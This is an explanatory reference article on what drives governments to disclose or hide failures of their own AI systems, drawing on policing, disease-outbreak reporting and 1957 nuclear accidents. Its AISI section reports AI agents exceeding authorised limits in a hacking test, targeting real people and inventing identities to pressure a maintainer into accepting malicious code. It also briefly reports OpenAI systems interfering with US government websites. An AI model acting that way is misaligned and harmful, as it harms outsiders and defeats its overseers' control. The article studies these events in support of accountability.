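# What determines whether governments disclose failures of their own AI systems

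## What counts as a government AI failure, and what does disclosing it mean?

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham in England, gave a safety committee a document about fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The document cited a match between the club and West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the false reference, according to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

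Governments build, buy, test and use AI systems. "Government" here means any public body, from a ministry to a police force. When one of these systems goes wrong, the body that ran it usually holds most of the records, so everyone else depends on what that body chooses to disclose. States have faced the same choice with older technologies, especially nuclear power, hiding some accidents for years and admitting others within days.

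### Failure, near miss and vulnerability

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system, or the way people relied on it, caused or contributed to harm, or in which the system acted outside its authorised limits. Reliance mattered in the Birmingham case, where Copilot produced a falsehood, as such assistants sometimes do, and police staff passed it on without checking it.

The usual international reference point is a pair of definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call something an "AI incident" when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

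- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. Perset and Aranda count near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, as hazards. The term also covers standing risks, such as a bad design choice that has not yet led to anything.

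A July 2026 test shows how these terms differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Some of the agents targeted real people on the open internet instead. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. In OECD terms, that is a hazard. It is still an AI failure, and a near miss, because the agents went beyond what the testers had authorised, but a rule that covered only OECD "incidents" would not have applied to it.

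"Authorised limits" is open to interpretation, though, because a government that never writes the limits down can later argue that its system didn't cross any. AISI concedes that nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people.

The harm part of the definition is also open to dispute. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on sports grounds, decided to ban the Maccabi fans on 16 October 2025. The document with the invented match came a week later, so the match cannot have caused the original decision. But on 10 October the police had sent the group's chair a letter with questionable claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The group also had the later document when it met again on 24 October, and the ban stayed in place. On balance, AI did contribute to the harm, which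 the Home Affairs Committee describes as significant damage to relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. How much it contributed is hard to say, and an official who didn't want to file a report could make a reasonable case against filing one.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could exploit, and it can exist for years before it leads to an incident. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separating attacks on AI systems, such as model theft or poisoned training data, from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. This distinction is useful because disclosure calls for different caution in each case. A report of a malfunction mostly describes what happened, whereas a report of an unfixed flaw also helps attackers exploit it. Some governments have special procedures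 for deciding whether to reveal software flaws.

The line between AI failures and security incidents is not clean. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs a public database of AI incidents, points out in slides for NIST that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, so it is a security incident if a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. An agency could therefore classify the same event either way, and it would have better reasons not to disclose a security incident.

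### The roles a government can have

A government may develop an AI system itself, for instance in a defence laboratory, or buy one from a firm. It may deploy a system, meaning use it in its own work, whoever built it. It may also test systems that others have made and regulate the firms that make them. One ministry can do several of these at once.

The government's role largely determines what it can know. A developer has the training records and can look for a cause. A buyer may have little beyond the contract and the vendor's assurances. A deployer is closest to the people the system affects, but its leaders may not realise that AI was involved. In Birmingham, for example, the evidence suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not at first know about it.

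A less dramatic and probably more common example comes from California, where agencies report their use of high-risk automated decision systems to the state's technology department every year. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), the state reported none in one year and six the next, including systems it should have reported the year before. An agency that does not count a system as AI is unlikely to report that system's failures as AI failures.

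Testing is an unusual role because the tester creates the conditions for the failure. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). For its July exercise, it switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous hacking requests, which it can do as a trusted partner of the firms. The public cannot get the models without those filters, so few outsiders could have seen the same behaviour and reported it.

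A case from September 2026 is borderline because it affected government websites, but a company was responsible for the failure and for explaining it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's systems interfered with websites of the US education and commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company's knowledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had been slower to disclose AI incidents than it would have liked.

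Most writing on incident reporting has the regulator's role in mind. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), for example, incident reporting means a formal notification to a designated government body. That picture has a firm on one side and the state on the other. When an agency's own system fails, the state is on both sides. (Whether present reporting laws reach agencies at all is a separate matter.)

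### Reporting on oneself

A regulator can demand a firm's documents and punish it for lying, but a government that reports on itself can avoid disclosure in ways a firm cannot.

A government can classify evidence of an AI failure, marking it secret on the ground that its release would damage national security. The officials who make that judgement may be the ones the evidence would embarrass. Firms have trade secrets, but a regulator can usually read those.

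A government body also has a good deal of control over who investigates it. West Midlands Police commissioned the first review of its own decision from a national football policing unit. That review is dated 21 October 2025, two days before the document that contained the invented match. AISI chose METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the July incident, and was still working out the scope of the review with METR when it published. Somebody has to set the scope, so there is nothing sinister in AISI's involvement, but a firm under investigation by a regulator would not normally take part in that decision.

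Lawsuits are one of the main ways to get documents out of companies. They work less well against governments, because in many countries people can sue the state only where it has agreed to it by law.

However, some parts of a state have the job of checking others. The Home Office brought in the police inspectorate, and the Home Affairs Committee questioned the force twice. The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog for police in England and Wales, used its own powers to call in the case. By August 2026 its investigators had reviewed more than 600 pieces of evidence, and IOPC (2026) announced that they were investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member, but stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow. Few companies face that much scrutiny over a false sentence in a briefing. But a local police force is among the easier parts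 of a state to investigate, and an intelligence service is unlikely to be as open to investigation.

### Who gets told, and how much

Disclosure means telling someone outside the responsible body about a failure. Before that can happen, somebody inside usually has to tell a superior, which is not yet disclosure, though most of what comes later depends on it. Beyond the superior, the possible recipients run roughly in order of how much control the responsible body gives up:

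1. an independent office, such as an inspectorate or a watchdog, which can ask for more and may publish what it finds
2. a legislature in confidence, whose members can question officials but cannot repeat what they have learned
3. the people affected, who can ask for a correction or for compensation
4. another state, which can protect its own population and might also exploit the information
5. the public

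A public body can disclose a failure to one audience and not another without anyone planning it. On 1 December 2025 Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police, told the Home Affairs Committee that the invented match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. By then, the committee understands, people inside the force had told colleagues about the use of Copilot, but nobody had told the chief constable. He found out while the force was answering the inspectorate's inquiry, and he corrected the record in a letter of 12 January. A week later, according to the police watchdog, the IOPC, the force voluntarily referred a senior officer and a staff member to it over the force's use of AI.

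The public still has less information than Parliament. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, and it published that conclusion but not the evidence.

Concealment means withholding or misstating a failure that the responsible body knows about. Whether this case qualifies depends on whose knowledge counts as the force's. The committee concluded that Guildford did not intentionally mislead it, so if only the chief's knowledge counts, the force made an error on 6 January but concealed nothing. If its staff's knowledge counts too, the force concealed a failure by misstating it to Parliament, even though nobody in the room lied. Counting staff knowledge is the better test for judging institutions, because counting only the chief's rewards a chief who avoids asking questions. The committee made a similar point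 when it criticised Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had interacted with. AISI published an account about a week after the discovery. In Birmingham, by contrast, 81 days passed between the document with the false match and the letter that explained it.

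Disclosures differ in completeness as well as speed. AISI's was fairly complete. It named the models (17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and said that AISI was auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. A body can also disclose a failure without admitting its cause, but AISI immediately accepted part of the blame. It had misconfigured the task in some runs and had failed to reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models grew more capable.

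AISI (2026) did not publish a fuller account of the causes until 23 October, in a follow-up on the model's role in the incident. In simulated replications, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Publishing the facts before the causes is sensible, since waiting for a full explanation delays the warning. But the practice also lets a less candid agency say that the causes are "still under investigation" for as long as it likes.

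Disclosure was easier for AISI than it would be for most agencies. Nobody was harmed, and finding dangerous behaviour is AISI's job. The malicious code had also been on a public website where people had already challenged it, so the incident might soon have come out anyway.

### The concealments nobody can study

Outsiders can study only the concealments that later failed, which biases all the evidence on this subject. Suppose a government knows of 100 failures, discloses 20 and hides 80, and outsiders eventually uncover 8 of the hidden ones. A researcher then has 28 cases, 20 of them disclosures, and could conclude that the government discloses 71% of its known failures, when the true figure is 20%. In general, if a government discloses a share *d* of its known failures and each hidden one has a chance *p* of being uncovered, the share of disclosures in the visible record is *d* / (*d* +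 *p*(1 − *d*)), which overstates *d* whenever some failures stay hidden.

The failures that become public are also unusual. Anyone can look up whether West Ham ever played Maccabi Tel Aviv, but outsiders can't so easily check a wrong risk score in a welfare file. If concealment tends to fail when foreign instruments, journalists or opposition politicians detect something, then the visible cases will disproportionately be ones they exposed, and outside detection will look more dependable than it is.

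Databases of AI incidents have the same defect. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases in reputable news media. It therefore misses any failure that no journalist has written about. They plan to open the monitor to direct submissions. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests a mandatory, federally overseen US repository of first-hand reports that someone can investigate, with a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Turri would also link incident reports to the registers that some governments keep of their AI systems. The number of failures could then be compared with the number of systems, which the present record doesn't allow, although California's first count of systems was zero.

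The comparison with older technologies is even harder because hidden AI failures have had less time to come out. Nuclear accidents from the 1950s have had seventy years to become known through archives, defectors and memoirs, while an AI failure that a government hid in 2025 may not have been discovered yet.

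## What does a government weigh when it decides whether to stay silent?

Nobody can count the failures that governments have successfully hidden, but we can work out when a government would benefit from hiding one. A government that discloses an AI failure takes the blame immediately and may give an adversary useful information. If it stays silent, it avoids both problems unless an outsider finds out, in which case the blame is usually worse. While it stays silent, the fault may keep hurting people.

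### A simple model

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has five quantities:

- *B*, the blame and legal liability that follow disclosure
- *S*, the security loss when the information gets out
- *p*, the chance of outside detection
- *m*, the factor by which blame grows if someone exposes the concealment
- *R*, the further harm from not warning people or repairing the system, as the decision-maker values it

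Disclosure costs *B* + *S* for certain. Silence costs *R* for certain and, with probability *p*, a further *mB* + *S*, since adversaries learn just as much from an exposure as from an announcement. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when

*B* + *S* < *p*(*mB* + *S*) + *R*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than (*B* + *S* − *R*) / (*mB* + *S*).

Suppose *B* = 10, *S* = 5, *m* = 2 and *R* = 1. The government loses 15 if it discloses and expects to lose 25*p* + 1 if it stays silent, so silence is the better choice when *p*, the chance of getting caught, is below 0.56. A government that puts that chance at 50% will therefore stay silent.

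Now suppose the government can tell a confidential recipient, such as an inspector with a security clearance. This cuts the security loss of disclosure to 1, while public exposure would still cost 5. Disclosure now costs 11, and the threshold falls to 0.40. Other changes to the base case move it as follows:

| Change from the base case | Disclosure is cheaper once *p* passes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.56 |
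| Confidential recipient | 0.40 |
| No extra blame for concealment (*m* = 1) | 0.93 |
| Triple blame for concealment (*m* = 3) | 0.40 |
| Decision-maker cares more about further harm (*R* = 5) | 0.40 |
| Larger security loss (*S* = 20) | 0.73 |
| Double blame for the failure itself (*B* = 20) | 0.53 |

In the last row of this example, harsher blame slightly favours disclosure, which may be surprising because people often assume that it encourages hiding. Harsher blame makes silence riskier too, because exposure of a concealed failure multiplies the blame. As *B* grows, the threshold approaches 1/*m*. If concealment brings no extra blame, 1/*m* is 1, and harsher blame does encourage hiding.

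*R* depends on whose interests the decision-maker counts. If *R* is above 15, disclosure is the better choice even when there is no chance of getting caught. *R* would often be that high for a government that gave full weight to the interests of the people its system was harming.

### Why silence is hard to read

In some markets, sellers can't hide bad news by staying silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can withhold information about a product, and found that buyers assume the withheld information is unfavourable. The economist Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

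If used cars have inspection scores from 0 to 100, the seller with the best score shows it. Buyers then know that every other car scored lower, so the seller with the next best score gains by showing it too, and so on until only the seller with the worst score has no reason to show it. This argument assumes that sellers can't fake a score and that buyers know every seller has one.

Managers are often reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains that they can stay silent because outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to reveal. Suppose cars' inspection scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a quarter of sellers never had an inspection. Their cars are worth 50 on average. Another quarter of sellers have scores below 33, averaging about 17, and hide them. A buyer who sees no score can't distinguish the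 two groups and expects a car worth about 33, so every seller with a lower score does better by staying silent. If only 4% of sellers lacked an inspection, the cut-off would fall to about 17. Dye's later model, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, also finds that firms can withhold less when investors are more likely to learn that they have received information.

Governments are usually closer to the second kind of market. An agency that reports no AI failures may have had none, may have missed them, or may be hiding several. Outsiders who don't know that the agency uses AI have no reason to find its silence suspicious. California's initial count of zero high-risk systems would have given them little reason to suspect unreported failures.

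*Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, calls the extreme case a deep secret, in which a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. With a shallow secret, the public knows that the government is withholding a particular item. The difference affects *p* because people can't easily request a document they don't know exists, as the freedom-of-information blog Unredacted (2010) points out. Pozen's proposed remedy includes general disclosure without the specifics. For AI, that could mean an agency publicly acknowledging that it uses a type of system while keeping the system's workings secret. Outsiders would then at least know whom to ask about failures.

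### Who estimates the security loss?

Firms also have information that is costly to release. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information "proprietary" if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings, and uses the distinction to explain why managers disclose selectively. The equivalent for a government is the security loss *S*, which can be large when a report describes an unfixed flaw.

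But, as with classification, the officials who estimate *S* may be the ones facing *B*, and the public can't check their estimate without seeing the secret. If the true loss is 5 and an agency puts it at 50, the threshold in the example rises from 0.56 to 0.84, and silence looks prudent. People who work with secrets all day may sincerely overestimate the damage from releasing one, especially one that embarrasses them. A confidential recipient makes disclosure less dangerous and gives someone else a chance to question the estimate.

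### Who takes the blame?

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains ("negativity bias"). Weaver lists several strategies for avoiding blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the buck. Keeping an issue off the agenda is the closest to concealment, and it appeals to governments because they don't need to shift blame for a failure the public doesn't know about.

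Officials may overestimate *B*, though. In Miller and Reeves's experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, people thought better of executives who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of those who deflected it, apparently because accepting it made them look like better leaders. This is a good reason to accept responsibility once a failure is public, but a weaker reason to reveal a hidden one, because executives did best when there was no crisis at all, and voters see no crisis when a failure is successfully concealed.

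So far the model has treated the government as one decision-maker. In practice the official who decides may be gone before the costs of silence arrive. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering a failure in any given year. Over ten years the chance of exposure is 65%, above the 0.56 threshold, so a department that thinks a decade ahead should disclose. A minister who expects to leave in four years faces only a 34% chance and does better to keep quiet. Exposure can still hurt a former minister, but probably less than a serving one. The successor then inherits a harder problem, because disclosing the failure now means explaining the years of silence as well. (A successor from a rival party may be delighted to explain them.)

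Career interests also differ between levels of government. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) argue that officeholders avoid blame because it can harm their own goals, and they use the political scientist Christopher Hood's distinction between "blame makers" and "blame takers". When an agency reports a failure, its minister may become a blame taker by sharing the blame or a blame maker by joining the critics.

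Agencies have some reason to expect blame if they disclose failures. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan on how elected officials respond to performance data. The data made officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when it showed poor performance. An agency that publishes its AI error rates can therefore expect more blame for bad years than credit for good ones. It might reasonably prefer not to report failures early, even to a minister who would want to hear about them.

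The front-line staff who are often first to notice a problem have the least power to announce it. The nearest evidence comes from public health. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting*, a study of field epidemiologists in the Asia-Pacific region, found that political, bureaucratic and behavioural barriers obstruct reporting below the national level. Shortages of staff and diagnostic tests were also serious obstacles, so a missing report doesn't always mean that someone suppressed it. Still, a report can stop at any layer of management, and a clerk who doubts an AI system's output may have nothing to gain by saying so.

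A government can also choose not to test its system, an option the model leaves out. It then has no known failure to conceal. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, argue that a country with little incentive to report outbreaks won't run effective surveillance for them either. If the same is true of AI, punishing agencies only for concealing known failures would give them a reason to avoid looking for failures.

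### Evidence from disease outbreaks

Some of the best statistics on what states fail to report come from infectious disease. A government often learns of an outbreak before outsiders do, and reporting it can lead other countries to restrict trade and travel. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) modelled this decision as a game and concluded that disclosure depended on national self-interest because the legal duties to report were weak.

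The 2014 study tested the idea on meningitis reports from 54 African countries to the World Health Organization (WHO). After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination for pilgrims, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. Reporting cases could therefore bring more scrutiny to a country's own pilgrims. From 1996, countries had an incentive to report, because an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to those whose reports showed an epidemic.

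Laxminarayan and colleagues measured the yearly change in the share of countries reporting any cases between 1980 and 2002. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5.0% of countries, or almost three, stopped reporting each year compared with the earlier trend. Under the vaccine programme, 6.2% more countries reported each year. Reporting of measles, the control, showed no similar breaks. Relative to measles, the fall in meningitis reporting shrank to 3.4% and was only marginally significant, while the rise was slightly larger, at 6.6%. The evidence that rewards encourage reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that penalties discourage it.

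The fall was much larger outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of epidemics. Dye's theory would predict this. Few people would have believed a belt country that suddenly claimed to have no cases, but a country with only small past outbreaks could stop reporting without attracting attention.

The same pattern is some evidence against the possibility that the Saudi rule reduced meningitis itself by getting more people vaccinated. If it had, reporting should also have dropped sharply in the worst-affected countries, and it didn't. However, WHO standardised its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine programme began, which may account for some of the later rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues also caution that an observational study can't prove causation.

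In the model, a reward of 4 for disclosure lowers the threshold from 0.56 to 0.40, the same reduction that the confidential recipient produces. For similar reasons, governments that want agencies to report AI failures could offer them technical help or money for repairs.

A change in WHO's powers provides a test of *p*. In November 2002 WHO received an alert about a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, one of the earliest signs of the SARS epidemic. The Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for more information, and WHO issued no global alert until 12 March 2003. Under its rules at the time, WHO could not announce an outbreak without the affected state's consent. A reform agreed in 2005 let it publish what it had learned from other sources.

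*Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) examines what happened after the reform, using WHO's outbreak notices for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge expected the reform to matter most for countries politically distant from the United States, because they tend to face harsher border restrictions and get less help, and so had the most to gain from hiding outbreaks. Ge measures distance by how differently a country votes from the US in the UN General Assembly. After the reform, reporting by distant countries rose relative to reporting by countries closer to the US. For each extra unit of distance, the rise was about 8% in the simplest analysis and 38% in the one with the most controls (strictly, the rise is in one plus the number of notices). Because these estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

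The result held after Ge removed the notices that showed no sign of government cooperation, which could have come from WHO using its new power and not from governments becoming more open. The effect was also stronger for diseases that pose a high risk to travellers, which are more likely to prompt border restrictions. Distance from China or Russia had no comparable effect.

Both studies suggest that governments respond to incentives when they decide what to report. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) used data on the timeliness of outbreak reports between 1996 and 2014 and similarly concluded that unwillingness to report, as well as inability, causes delays. Better detection equipment alone would not remove that unwillingness. In the SARS case, WHO had the early signs but lacked the authority to publish them.

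### Are democracies more honest?

Covid-19 allowed researchers to compare the death tolls governments reported with an independent estimate, usually excess mortality, which is the number of deaths above normal for the period. According to research published by the Cato Institute, excess mortality is hard to fake because many separate registers record each death and would have to coordinate to manipulate the national total.

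By official figures, democracies had far more Covid deaths than autocracies. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*, found that this difference essentially reflected under-reporting in autocracies. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage*, also found a larger average gap between official and excess deaths in autocracies, after controlling for other influences. They suggest this is because autocracies can stop the domestic media from reporting an undercount and have more power over the health authorities that do the counting.

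These averages don't show that democratic officials are more honest. According to Gizmodo, Shayo and Karlinsky found that accurate Covid reporting went together with constraints on a government's ability to manipulate information, and found less evidence that culture or economic incentives mattered. They did not claim that the constraints caused the accuracy. Some undercounting may also be unintentional, since a bureaucracy that demands certainty before it attributes a death to Covid will undercount. Ge's results for democracy are also mixed, and the effect of political distance from the US remained after allowing for regime type.

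The most plausible reading is that democracies report more accurately on average because their officials find it harder to hide things. If so, the advantage should be smaller where the press, courts and legislature have little access, as with military and intelligence agencies. Regime type is probably a poor guide to how those agencies would handle an AI failure.

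## Why were some nuclear accidents hidden for years?

In the autumn of 1957, two plants that made plutonium for nuclear weapons, one in the Soviet Union and one in Britain, had serious accidents eleven days apart. The Soviet government admitted nothing for almost 32 years. Newspapers reported the accident in Britain within days, although the British government kept the full report of the official inquiry secret for three decades. This difference fits the pattern in the Covid figures, but Britain and the United States also withheld a good deal of information when their weapons programmes were involved.

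### Kyshtym, 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste overheated and exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the southern Urals. The plant's workers lived in a closed city that did not appear on published maps, so the accident later took the name of the nearby town of Kyshtym. The historian Kate Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the blast threw a 160-ton cement cap into the air. The explosion released 20 million curies of radioactivity, about two million of which spread over neighbouring farmland.

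Fallout reached 87 villages, where people were bringing in the harvest. Soldiers in protective suits arrived the next day and told the farmers to bury their crops, and children helped with bare hands. In several villages the radiation was high enough to give a life-threatening dose within a month. According to Brown, the authorities emptied the three most contaminated villages within ten days and four more by the end of 1958. They had planned to move others, but rebuilding villages was expensive, so they bought up and destroyed the most contaminated produce instead.

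In the closed city, where employees had signed oaths of secrecy, 3,000 people quit their jobs over the following months. The managers needed their skilled workers, so they spent 11 million rubles on public relations to persuade residents that the city was safe. They had less reason to win over the farmers.

The first detailed public account came from Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist living in London, who mentioned the disaster in passing in an article about dissident scientists. In *Two decades of dissidence*, Medvedev (1976) wrote that buried nuclear waste had exploded "like a violent volcano", that the wind had carried the fallout hundreds of miles and that hundreds of people had died. He dated the explosion to 1958 and placed it near the wrong town.

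Medvedev had assumed that Western experts already knew about the accident, but Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called his story "a figment of the imagination", as Patterson (1979) recounts in a review of the book Medvedev wrote in reply. For the book, Medvedev went through Soviet research papers on radioactive lakes, soil and animals. The researchers had presented the contamination as experimental and left out the location, but it was far too extensive for any responsible experiment. Soviet scientists had even described some of this work at a Geneva conference in 1971, in a session chaired by Hill, and nobody asked a question.

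When American nuclear officials visited the Soviet Union in 1978, they showed their hosts a newspaper article about the accident, and the hosts said they knew nothing about it. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the explosion until June 1989. A deputy minister said that more than 10,000 people had been "urgently evacuated" and that there had been no casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Brown's account, in which most of the evacuation took far longer than ten days and several dozen people went to hospital with radiation poisoning.

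The official reason for the secrecy was that the plant was military. This was a legitimate concern in 1957, since details of the waste could have helped an adversary estimate the plant's plutonium output. The concern was weaker by 1961, because an informant had by then given the CIA the plant's approximate location, its postal code name and its manager's surname. After that, continued silence mostly kept Soviet citizens uninformed.

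### What did the CIA know?

In November 1977 Critical Mass, an American campaign group, accused the CIA of hiding the 1957 Soviet nuclear accident at Kyshtym for nearly 20 years (NZPA, *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*). Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War* that the agency had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept it from the public to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, an American plutonium site.

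The CIA certainly heard about an accident early. The documents that Critical Mass obtained are reproduced in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a file from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power in the US. They include these reports:

- **May 1958:** Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair said that an accidental atomic explosion that spring was common knowledge at home. The accepted version was that several score people had died.
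- **March 1959:** After an accident in the winter of 1957, shops in one city stopped selling milk and meat. A few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing their own radiation counters.
- **August 1959:** Contaminated soil had forced the authorities to resettle several communities.
- **February 1961:** Waste from a plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas, and villagers had moved to new homes with only the clothes they were wearing. The same informant knew of an explosion at the plant in March 1958 but not whether it was nuclear or chemical.

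By early 1961, the CIA had several reports of a serious accident in roughly the right place, but they were mostly hearsay, their dates conflicted, and none identified an exploding waste tank. After Medvedev's article appeared, the agency's image analysts looked for a waste burial ground near the town he had named. It was the wrong town, and in December 1976 they reported finding nothing. But the CIA may have had better information that it didn't release. Of the 29 relevant items it identified, it withheld 15, and three of the 14 it released were press or broadcast items that were already public.

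The agency's stated reasons for withholding documents don't establish its motive. It cited classification, personal privacy and the law protecting intelligence sources and methods. Even if it wanted to spare the nuclear industry embarrassment, it could hardly have cited that as a reason, because the Freedom of Information Act has no exemption for it.

Advisers had suggested that the CIA publish an unclassified account of the Kyshtym accident to correct exaggerated stories in the press. In a secret October memo, CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), the agency's acting head of scientific intelligence recommended against it. He wrote that Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear safety and waste storage, and that the CIA could get "caught in the middle". He added that the agency was under no pressure at the time to release anything.

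So nuclear politics did give the CIA a reason to stay silent in 1978, but the memo is about protecting the CIA itself. Its author thought a waste explosion was scientifically incredible. If he was right, publication would have helped the industry by contradicting Medvedev. Rabl's claim is possible but unproven. For the years before 1976, no released document gives protecting the industry as a motive, and the agency's ordinary reluctance to expose its sources is enough to explain the silence.

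The Department of Energy had a more direct interest, because it managed America's own weapons waste. In January 1978 Dale Myers, a senior official there, told a congressional committee chairman that the CIA reports gave "no basis whatsoever" for blaming mismanaged waste. He wrote that the department's safety analysts had not been able to think of a credible way for waste to explode.

Myers may well have believed this. The CIA official wrote the same thing in a secret memo, where he had no public to reassure. Scientists at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory accepted that there had been a large accident, but the laboratory's Stanley Auerbach argued that the contamination contained far too little caesium relative to strontium to have come from old waste. He said this in a briefing transcribed in the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). When a commissioner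 asked whether he had seen secret intelligence on the accident, he called it a difficult question and didn't answer directly. *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, rejected a waste accident and blamed general Soviet carelessness.

The officials were wrong about the waste. Most of them worked for institutions that stored or produced similar material, which may have made the idea harder to accept. Outsiders would have had trouble telling sincere disbelief from concealment, since officials would have denied the same thing in either case.

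### Windscale, 1957

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors, or "piles", that made plutonium for British bombs. Inside them, neutrons knocked atoms in the graphite core out of place, which stored energy. Operators periodically heated the graphite to release this energy. *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011) describes how one such release led to a fire. The operators began the release on 7 October, found that parts of the core still held energy, and heated it again. The temperature rose faster than they expected, a fuel canister burst, and the uranium caught fire in the cooling air. Filters on the chimneys caught much of the radioactivity, but some escaped.

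The Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran the site, couldn't keep this fire secret. Radioactive iodine settles on grass and gets into cows' milk, so protecting people meant stopping milk sales. By 14 October The Times was reporting that farms near Windscale could not sell their milk, and the Authority paid farmers for what they had to throw away. The public therefore got the most useful warning quickly. The press also reassured them, calling the fire a "mishap" and reporting that radiation levels outside were "very small and not dangerous".

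But the government apparently concealed an earlier leak from the site. Lord Hatch, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that it had hidden an accident earlier in 1957 that affected more than 800 farms, whose milk the public went on drinking (Hansard, 1989). Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* also describes a covered-up release of strontium-90 that year. Without a fire or a milk ban, the public had little reason to suspect a leak.

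On 15 October, the Authority's chairman announced an inquiry into the fire, led by the physicist Sir William Penney. Penney had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, so he was not an outsider. His committee interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits and reported to the chairman on 26 October, according to the published edition of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

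Penney's report came at an awkward time for Harold Macmillan, the prime minister. Since 1946 US law had restricted what Americans could share about nuclear technology. Andrew Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the restrictions covered civilian as well as military information. Macmillan had just been to Washington, where President Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to relax the law for Britain. Daxue Sun describes him returning with the "special relationship" restored after the Suez crisis and finding the report on his desk.

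Macmillan wrote in his diary that the report was scrupulously honest, but that publishing it as it stood might put Congress's agreement at risk. Documents rarely state a motive this plainly, but the government papers released in 1988 contained a second one. According to *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), Learning on Screen's catalogue entry for a radio report, Macmillan ordered a rewrite after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry.

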